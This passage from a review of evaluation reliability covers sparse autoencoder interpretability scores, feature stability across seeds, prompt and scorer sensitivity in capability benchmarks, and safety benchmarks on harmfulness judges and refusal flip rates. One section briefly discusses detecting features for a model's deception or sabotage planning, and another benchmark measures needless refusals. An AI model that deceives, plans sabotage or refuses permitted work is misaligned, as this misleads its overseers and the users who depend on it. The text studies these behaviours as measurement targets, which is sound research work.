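### Which architecture is more interpretable

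The three architectures limit the number of active features in different ways. The standard SAE penalises activations, BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in each batch, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Their mean scores show that a claim about interpretability can depend on the metric.

| Architecture | Pythia, simulation | Pythia, detection | Apertus, simulation | Apertus, detection |
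|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.637 | 0.618 |
| BatchTopK | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.508 | 0.700 |
| Matryoshka | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.675 | 0.619 |

The Matryoshka SAE ranks last on simulation and first on detection on Pythia-160M, and the BatchTopK SAE does the same on Apertus-8B. Some of these gaps are too small to be meaningful, but an author who reported only simulation scores could still reach the opposite conclusion from one who reported only detection scores. The study also used only one trained SAE of each kind per model, and the three for Apertus-8B differed in training length and partly in dictionary size, so the gaps may not come from architecture.

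A fairer comparison would train several SAEs of each architecture with different seeds, score them all on the same texts and report more than one metric. The choice of scorer may matter less. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same scorer throughout, but *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, reports that scores from GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 with the original scores from GPT-5-mini. The two models are closely related, though, so a scorer from another developer might agree less.

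A bias present under every setting adds no variance, so a variance decomposition cannot detect it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a possible source of such bias in fuzzing data from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. The software highlighted an average of 1.9 tokens in the correct examples and 3.6 in the incorrect ones. A simple rule that was given the number of tokens highlighted in each incorrect example, but did not use the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%. The language models that scored the same features reached 83.8%.

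When Chen gave both kinds of example the same pattern of highlights, the rule did no better than chance, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, hardly changed, so that scorer was apparently not relying on the highlights. Even so, a high fuzzing score on the original data is weak evidence for a description, because a method that ignored the description could score higher. Chen did not find that any published ranking was wrong.

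### The autoencoder's own seed

All of these scores are computed for a fixed dictionary, but retraining the SAE with another seed produces a different one. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random initial weights. Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it back into the activations. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors matched it to the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

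Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from separate training runs shared only 30% of their features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, and 42% on a layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,000. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Standard SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active features per token. Features found in fewer runs had lower detection scores on average, but some scored well, including an unmatched feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, which scored 0.87.

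A feature can fail to reappear because it is noise, or because the new SAE represents the same information differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features in a run were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors and used a smaller dictionary.

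Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features to compensate for their lower activity. Many of the unstable features responded to spelling, and 39% of their descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

The unstable features also occupied a similar part of the activation space in every run. If several concepts lie in one plane, many sets of directions describe it equally well, so two SAEs can capture the same plane with different features. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features shared a plane. Those 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time, while the others almost always did.

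The evidence from GPT-2 itself is weaker. The unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a good deal. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run worked about equally well in others, which is better evidence of a common structure. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this mechanism explains every unstable feature.

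Explanation scores are a poor guide to reproducibility. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, yet feature descriptions could still get high detection scores. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on large weights to SAE training on Pythia-70M. Among the features that survived training, the share common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, while the average explanation score hardly changed. The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features, so much of the increase in that share may come from the smaller dictionary.

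### Wrong features from the wrong sparsity

Training an SAE also requires choosing its sparsity, the average number of features active on each token. Researchers usually treat this as a trade-off in which fewer active features are easier to interpret but reconstruct the activations less accurately. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that some values are wrong, because an SAE with too few active features learns mixtures of concepts.

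Suppose a model represents two concepts as perpendicular unit vectors *a* and *b*, and the SAE may use only one feature per token. When both concepts are present, a correct feature for *a* misses *b*, which gives a squared error of 1. Tilting the feature towards *b* by 0.1 radians lowers this error to 0.80 and raises the error when *a* occurs alone from 0 to only 0.01. If the concepts ever occur together, some small tilt reduces the average error, so training moves the SAE away from the correct features.

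Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this on synthetic data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with a sparsity of 11 recovered them. An SAE with a sparsity of 5 learned only mixtures of features, yet its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE they built from the correct features. Researchers commonly compare architectures by reconstruction at equal sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct SAE.

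Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an indirect measure, the similarity of the learned features to one another, which was lowest at the right sparsity on the synthetic data. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this measure and a set of classification tasks both pointed to about 200 active features, while many public SAEs use fewer than 100. In one Gemma layer, the measure was almost flat over a wide range, so it is better at ruling out numbers of active features that are far too low than at finding the best one.

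Stability across seeds is also inconclusive, because reproducible features may still be the wrong ones. In the GPT-2 experiments, reducing the number of active features from 80 to 32 raised the stable share from 50% to 62%. If the sparser SAEs had learned mixtures, those mixtures could well recur with every seed, because they come from correlations in the data.

### Safety uses of single features

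Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that the model will never lie. The seed results make this difficult. If about a third of one dictionary's features are missing from eight others, not finding a deception feature in one dictionary is little evidence that the model does not represent deception.

Using a feature already found is less demanding, because researchers can test how it affects the model's behaviour, whether or not another seed would have produced it. Its explanation score cannot replace this test. Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia-70M by adding single features to its activations, and a judge decided whether the output had moved towards the described concept. Without the weight penalty, steering succeeded in 6.3% of attempts, and success had a correlation of only 0.06 with the explanation score. With the penalty, the success rate was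 13.0% and the correlation was 0.14. The 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid description, and counting those as failures would reduce it to 8.0%.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that low sparsity contributes to such disappointing results. Steering with a mixed feature adds several concepts and may subtract concepts that rarely occur with the intended one. Their example is a feature for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

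Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and training briefly again. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. For safety work, though, selecting stable features could remove a feature for something rare, such as planning sabotage. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they looked unimportant in tests that averaged over ordinary text. A sabotage feature could look unimportant in such tests too. To find out whether it matters, researchers would have to remove it and measure the effect on texts where the behaviour occurs.

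## Crossed experiments on capability benchmarks

A crossed experiment can show how often a new setting would reverse the order of two models, which a variance decomposition without interactions cannot. In a *crossed* experiment, every model answers the same questions under every prompt, seed or scoring rule in the study. Testing four models under five prompts takes 20 runs. For each of the six pairs of models, researchers can then check whether the leader under one prompt still leads under the others.

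To exclude near ties, researchers often count a reversal only if one model leads another by some margin, such as two points, under one prompt and trails it by at least that margin under a different prompt. Rerunning the same prompt shows how many reversals happen by chance.

### Formats and separators

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent versions of a prompt, differing only in punctuation, spacing, capital letters and option labels. They tested six language models on 53 classification tasks, usually with ten random formats per task. Later papers often quote the most extreme result, a gap of 76 percentage points between two formats for LLaMA-2-13B, but the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points.

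Formats also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B reversed equally often, but only 47% of their reversals were significant in both directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises a larger experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues on 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions also changed the rankings.

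Many benchmark prompts show the model a few solved examples before the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between these examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A researcher could put any of the models in first place by choosing the separator. Greater model size did not reduce the gap, which on a test of common sense was 29 points for the 8B Llama model and 40 for the 70B one.

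The gap for GPT-4o was even larger, at 45.6 points, but most of it came from one character, the question mark, which gave a score of 33.0%. GPT-4o's average score was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark result accounts for more than half of the variance, and without it the standard deviation would be below six points. A range depends on the two most extreme results and can only grow as researchers try more settings, so it is a poor measure of how much two reasonable teams would disagree.

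Part of the problem may be that models fail to recognise where one example ends and the next begins. When Su and colleagues named the separator in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.2 points on MMLU.

### A different prompt for each model

A fixed prompt may suit one model better than another, so some researchers compare models under the best prompt for each. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a public leaderboard, using HELM's standard prompt and four alternatives. Two of the alternatives came from software that searches for good instructions or examples. Taking each model's best result changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows three of these changes, with scores in percent.

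| Benchmark | Models | Standard prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3 Mini | 76.3 / 77.1 | 80.6 / 78.4 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 / 84.0 | 90.7 / 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3 Mini | 21.0 / 34.0 | 35.3 / 34.7 |

The 95% intervals for these scores extend about two to three points on either side, so the models are nearly tied on MMLU-Pro under both prompts. Changing the prompt turns a near tie into a clear lead on GSM8K and does the reverse on MedCalc-Bench. No model clearly wins any of the three benchmarks under one prompt and clearly loses it under the other.

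Asking the models to reason step by step produced nearly all of the average improvement, raising the mean score from 61.4% to 66.2%. The search software added 0.1 points. o3 Mini already reasons before it answers, so the standard prompt compares it with models that have to answer immediately. Whether to allow written reasoning is a definitional setting, and much of the reordering probably reflects this choice rather than a fragile measurement.

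Developers who choose their own prompts can also gain an advantage over competitors. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search. The main leaderboard for these models lets each developer set the prompt. A developer who chose the best of about 40 prompts for each of 11 datasets could move bge-large from fifth to third among six models. Someone who controlled every model's prompts could put any of the six first, including the one that normally came last. That second result is an upper bound, because developers don't set their competitors' prompts.

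The best prompt is also hard to identify. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts on five random samples of questions. For the small model Phi-3-mini on 200 mathematics problems, the rankings from two samples had an average correlation of 0.91, but the same prompt came first in both only 20% of the time. The good prompts had nearly equal scores, although the bad ones were easy to recognise. The top prompt's lead is therefore partly luck, as expected when choosing the best of many results.

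### Reading the answer

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring method. Likelihood scoring counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write anything. If the model would have begun its answer with "The correct answer is", its probabilities for a bare letter may not reliably predict the option it would have chosen.

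The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, it scored four open models both by likelihood and by having a judge compare the models' written answers with the key. Likelihood scoring was not available for the three commercial models. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates.

| Benchmark | Likelihood, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
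|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With likelihood scoring on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of the four open models. Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%. When a judge scored its written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The low scores therefore came from the scoring rule, not from a loss of knowledge.

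The fair comparison is between the same four models. Adding three stronger models raises the correlation because models with very different scores rarely swap ranks, so the 0.90 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is weak evidence about close competitors. Among the four open models, the correlation on GPQA was still only 0.50 with a judge.

A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, software that recognises equivalent formulas gave a correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. The important difference seems to be whether a rule recognises a correct answer in any form.

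Hua and colleagues had human annotators grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompt templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA questions. Rewording the prompt therefore did change many answers to hard questions, even if the changes partly cancelled out in the average.

Switching from likelihoods to a judge changes both the grader and what it grades. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, isolated one part of this change. They still compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but read them after an added "ANSWER:" line instead of at the start of the reply. For each pair of models, they measured how much the difference in accuracy varied over five wordings. How much of this variation was a scoring artifact depended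 on the task. On questions about networks of nodes, the new position reduced the variation in 36 of 45 comparisons, and the median fell from 25 points to 5. On questions about molecules and music, it made almost no difference.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how rewording an LLM judge's prompt affects its verdicts. They took judge prompts from published evaluations, wrote four paraphrases of each, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Repeating an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 in their main table, though the text reports a fall to 0.24. Human graders given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

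To find out whether these changes affected rankings, they had one judge score four models under all five wordings.

| Task | Mean Kendall correlation between rankings | Changed rank positions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0% |
| Dialogue on set topics | 0.83 | 10% |
| Dialogue with personas | 0.80 | 10% |
| Summary quality | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness of factual answers | 0.18 | 43% |

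The models' ranking never changed for everyday dialogue, but for factual answers GPT-4o ranged from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to last. Yet single verdicts had agreed better on correctness (kappa 0.47) than in the kind of judging used for everyday dialogue (0.28). So unstable verdicts are a poor guide to unstable rankings, probably because rankings also depend on the gaps between models. Some of the ranking changes may not be due to wording, since about 10% of verdicts changed even when the same prompt was run again.

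The results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, who varied the tested model's prompt and kept the judge's instructions fixed. Replacing their judge with one from another company barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge, but deciding whether an answer matches "B" leaves little room for interpretation. The unstable judge of factual answers also had a correct answer to compare with, but it had to grade accuracy and completeness on a scale from 1 to 5. The two studies support using a judge, or equally good software, to recognise short, definite answers. They do not show that rankings from graded judgements will hold under a new wording. A direct test would cross the tested model's prompts with the judge's prompts in one experiment, which neither study did.

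*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar effect on a small scale. Two equivalent judge prompts gave different majority verdicts on several of ten questions, even with 20 runs per prompt on each question. More runs with a single wording would not have revealed the disagreement.

Subasic and colleagues recommend combining the verdicts from several wordings. When they kept only verdicts that more than half of the wordings supported, the correlation with human scores on one dataset was 0.63, versus 0.54 for a plain average. But this rule leaves out the answers on which the wordings disagree most. A version that used the average for those answers beat the plain average on only one of three datasets, so much of the apparent gain may come from omitting hard cases.

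### Emergent abilities and the scoring metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of the sudden jumps in performance came from metrics such as exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer.

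Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer, errors in the digits are independent, and there are four models of increasing size.

| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten digits are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Per-digit accuracy rises steadily with model size, while exact match stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a 100-question test, the smallest model would most likely score exactly zero on exact match, which makes the later jump look even sharper. Both metrics rank the four models the same way, so the choice between them affects only the conclusion about whether the ability appeared suddenly.

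Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves. They also showed that most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, never produced a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, disputes their claim that the abilities "evaporate" and considers their threshold for counting a jump very strict. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts their criticism of accuracy thresholds but reports discontinuous changes in small models even with continuous measures. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for some genuine jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, still describes the suddenness as contested.

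The best metric depends on what someone wants to know. For someone who needs all ten digits to be correct, the jump in exact match is real. Someone trying to forecast the ability should also measure accuracy per digit, because it rises long before exact match does. The reanalysis therefore weakens the claim that such jumps are unpredictable, but not the claim that larger models can do things that smaller ones cannot.

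### Reasoning gains under repeated runs

In early 2025, many groups reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had improved the mathematical reasoning of small open models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) found that the original evaluations used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, from 1 to 64 runs, and maximum answer lengths from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Many relied on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, so one more correct answer raised the score by 3.3 percentage points.

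They repeated the evaluations with the same software, ten seeds for each AIME exam, and a temperature tuned to each model. The table shows the average scores and the standard deviations between runs for R1-Distill-1.5B and four models that other groups developed from it.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
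| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but Open-RS1 was no better than its starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR made robust gains across benchmarks.

They may have been too severe on some of the others. They argue in part that the improvements lie within the spread of the starting model's single runs, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run. Judged by the averages, STILL-3's six-point gain on the 2024 exam is 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably real for those 30 questions. On the 2025 exam the gain is only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. STILL-3 may have improved its benchmark accuracy on one exam without improving its generalized accuracy.

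Other gains remained in the reanalysis. OpenThinker, a 7B model trained on written reasoning, scored 30.5% on the 2024 exam and 26.0% on the 2025 exam, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model. Reinforcement learning also clearly improved models that had not already learned to reason. The reanalysis therefore discredits a group of reported improvements to one kind of small model, but not training for reasoning in general.

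### Newer models and agents

To test whether larger and newer models still have these problems, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in popular benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Added characters are symbols such as quotation marks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

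| Model | Typos and spacing | Added characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's score, but careful evaluators do not add them by accident, so the paraphrase column is a better guide to whether two teams' results would disagree. Paraphrasing caused only small losses except for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases may look harmless because a language model wrote them, in wording that other models handle easily. A single alteration changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases, but this figure counts a swap between nearly tied models the same as a swap between models with very different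 scores.

They also report that alterations account for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers are correct. They call this share an upper bound because they ran each condition only once, so it includes run-to-run variation. On the biology test's 80 uncertain questions, a model that ignored the wording would still show a share of 51% by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, which should reduce this variation.

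Results on open-ended tasks are mixed. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how unusual a model's outputs are, found a median correlation of 0.75 between rankings under five wordings, with only ten responses per model for each wording. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of automated peer reviewers, found a Kendall correlation of 0.867 between rankings under the original and paraphrased prompts, on the measure that depended most on the prompt. With six systems, this means that one pair swapped places, and the original prompts had not clearly separated that pair either.

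Wording can also affect results by changing whether a model uses a tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave six open models programs that could answer questions about molecules exactly. Qwen3-8B, for example, used the program to count a molecule's atoms under four wordings, but under the fifth it tried to count them itself and got the answer wrong. Models were right at least 97% of the time when they used the program, so their accuracy depended mainly on how often they used it. If a model is right 98% of the time with the program and 45% without it, a wording that leads it to use the program on 60% of questions instead of all of them lowers its accuracy from 98% to 77%.

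With a margin of five points, 4 of the 15 pairs of models reversed their order on molecules when they had tools, 4 on music and 2 on mathematics. No pair reversed without tools. Putting the program's output directly into the prompt made the comparisons stable again. For the three models tested, the built-in format for calling tools also removed the extra sensitivity on molecules, but it removed only part of it on tasks where the tools gave intermediate results. The practical loss in accuracy was small on average. Choosing the best model under one wording and using it under the others lost three points on music and less than one point elsewhere.

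An agent also needs a scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between model rankings across scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing research. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.00 to 0.58 for the lower figure. In a small test for *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's success rate on 15 customer-service tasks from 67% to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still came first or tied for first under all four scaffolds, and the other two models never differed by more than one task.

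Agents vary so much between runs that these comparisons require repeated runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) crossed five settings, including the model, the time limit and the information given to the agent. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others, and a reliable comparison took about five runs per configuration. The information given to the agent had a larger effect than the size of the model.

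Five runs may be far too few when agents perform similarly. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the ranking of several coding agents reversed when the underlying model changed. But distinguishing the agents on a single model would have taken 39 to 113 runs of each, so the reversal could be due to chance.

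## Crossed experiments on safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks often lack the kind of answer key that experts accept for most capability benchmarks, because people disagree about whether a reply is harmful, biased or too cautious. Evaluators therefore have to choose how to draw out a model's behaviour and what counts as safe. Crossed experiments have varied both choices. These choices can change safety scores a great deal without always changing which model looks safer.

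### A reversal rate for pairs of models

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on about 295 questions from each of five benchmarks. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen tests whether models can recognise implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks for needless refusals.

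The experiment combined four prompt templates with zero, three or five solved examples. For each of these 12 combinations, it scored the model's free text at three temperatures and also scored the answer options by likelihood. That makes 48 configurations in total, or 12 for CrowS-Pairs, which allows only likelihood scoring. Across all models and benchmarks, the experiment has 612 cells.

Their *reversal rate* compares two models on one benchmark. It is the share of all configurations won by the model with fewer wins. If model A wins 40 of 48 configurations, model B wins 6 and they tie in 2, the rate is 6/48, or 12.5%. It is zero if one model never wins, and it cannot exceed 50%. The table shows the highest rate among the three pairs of models.

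| Benchmark | All configurations | Free text only | Likelihood only | Orders reached, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 5 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 5 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | n/a | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the configuration. One of the six appears only at a temperature of 0.7, which Li and colleagues class as a stress test.

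If three equally good models differed only by chance, 48 independent configurations would produce all six orders more than 99% of the time, so seeing all six is weak evidence that the settings favour different models. The reversal rate is also weak evidence, because it counts a lead of one question the same as a lead of fifty. Two equally good models would have a rate of about 44% by chance. A high rate can therefore mean either that the settings favour different models or that the models are nearly tied. Distinguishing between these requires the size of the leads.

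### Likelihood scores, free text and three harnesses

On TruthfulQA, the gaps between models were too large to be near ties. All 12 likelihood configurations ranked the models in the same order. In a check on subsets of the questions, using the simplest template, likelihood scoring put Mistral first and Yi last. Free-text scoring put Yi first and Qwen last, with at least 15 points between neighbouring models. Much of the 47.9% therefore comes from the disagreement between likelihood and free-text scoring.

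Scoring does not explain the other benchmarks equally well. On ToxiGen and XSTest, the rate for free text alone is at least as high as the rate for all configurations together. A stable ranking also does not prove that a scoring method is right. Likelihood scoring gave the steadiest rankings here but the least steady in Hua and colleagues' experiment on school science questions.

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B in three popular harnesses with the same nominal settings. On TruthfulQA, it scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a span of 21.7 points. On BBQ, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect. Each harness drew its own sample of 300 questions, but sampling alone would typically shift the difference between two scores by only about four points.

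The harnesses give different results mainly because they score different things. The first compares the likelihoods of the full answers, the second joins the choices together before ranking them, and the third compares the likelihoods of the letters A to D. The prompts also differ, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Publishing the temperature, the number of examples and the seed is therefore not enough for others to reproduce the score.

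Some differences between scores come from plain mistakes. An early version of the *SafetyRepro* software cut off the end of long prompts, which removed the test question. This was an error whatever the evaluator wanted to measure, because no reasonable estimand includes questions that the model never received. After the researchers fixed this and seven other faults, individual scores changed by up to 51 points.

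### Twelve versions of a judge's instructions

Subasic and colleagues found that rewording a judge's instructions changed many of its verdicts on dialogue, summaries and facts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar test on harmfulness. Six models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each answered the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers under 12 sets of instructions.

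Zhang instructed the judge either to assess an answer claim by claim or to give one overall verdict, and either gave it the persona of an expert or used neutral language. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations, all with the same definition of harm. The table shows the percentage of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labeled harmful.

| Instructions | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
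|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Claim by claim, neutral | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Overall verdict, expert | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |
| Overall verdict, neutral | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 |

The rate ranges from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points, and rewording the instructions alone changed it by up to 20.1 points within a row. The design of the instructions also matters, since the average rate across the three wordings rises from 20.6% in the first row to 29.9% in the last. Under a regulatory limit of 20%, DeepSeek V3 would have passed with three of the twelve sets of instructions and failed with the other nine.

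The ranking of the models was much more stable. The average Kendall correlation between rankings was 0.89, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every set of instructions. Zhang reports that GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places in 84% of resampled datasets, but this counts a swap of any size between any two of the 12 sets of instructions. In the published rates, no pair of models reverses by as much as two points. A stricter wording raised the rates of most models together, and such shifts largely cancel when models are compared.

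Copyright requests, such as asking for the text of a protected work, caused most of the swing. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. The rate averaged over all six models moved by about 12 points, and copyright requests can account for about 10 of those points. The swing for chemical and biological requests was 4.3 points, so the problem is much smaller for an evaluator concerned with weapons, although 4.3 points is still large compared with an average harmful rate of 5.5%.

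Zhang had no human labels, so it is unknown which instructions are most accurate. Adding wordings would improve the estimate of the average verdict under reasonable instructions. But if the goal is to estimate an expert panel's verdict, each wording has an unknown bias, and averaging twelve wordings may not remove it.

A supplementary experiment with three judge models shows why every judge should be tested with every wording of the instructions. GLM-5 called 14.2% of answers harmful and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 7.9% harmful, but GLM-5 used only the third wordings, while Sonnet used the first two wordings of the claim-by-claim instructions. With the third wordings, Sonnet had averaged about 17% in the main experiment. So GLM-5 was probably the more lenient judge, and its higher rate in the supplementary experiment came from the instructions.

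### Refusals that change between runs

Even with fixed instructions, a model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next. *The Instability of Safety* tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The *flip rate* is the share of requests whose label varied across runs.

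Averaged over the four models, the flip rate across five seeds was 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one. The flip rate rises with the number of runs, since each run is another chance for a different label. Across all 20 runs, 24.9% of requests flipped. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced this to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance reduced it to 17.8%, so much of the instability involves partial compliance.

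Some flips came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five runs for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it alone would produce about 51 of the model's 81 flips. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of the 643 requests with identical text in all runs, so this noise depends on the model being judged.

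For Llama 3.1 8B, the study also measured how often the verdict from fewer than five replies matched the majority verdict from all five.

| Replies used | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

These figures overstate how well small samples perform, because the replies used are among the five that determine the majority. If each reply to a request were equally likely to get either of two labels, one reply would match the majority of five 69% of the time but would match a new reply only half the time.

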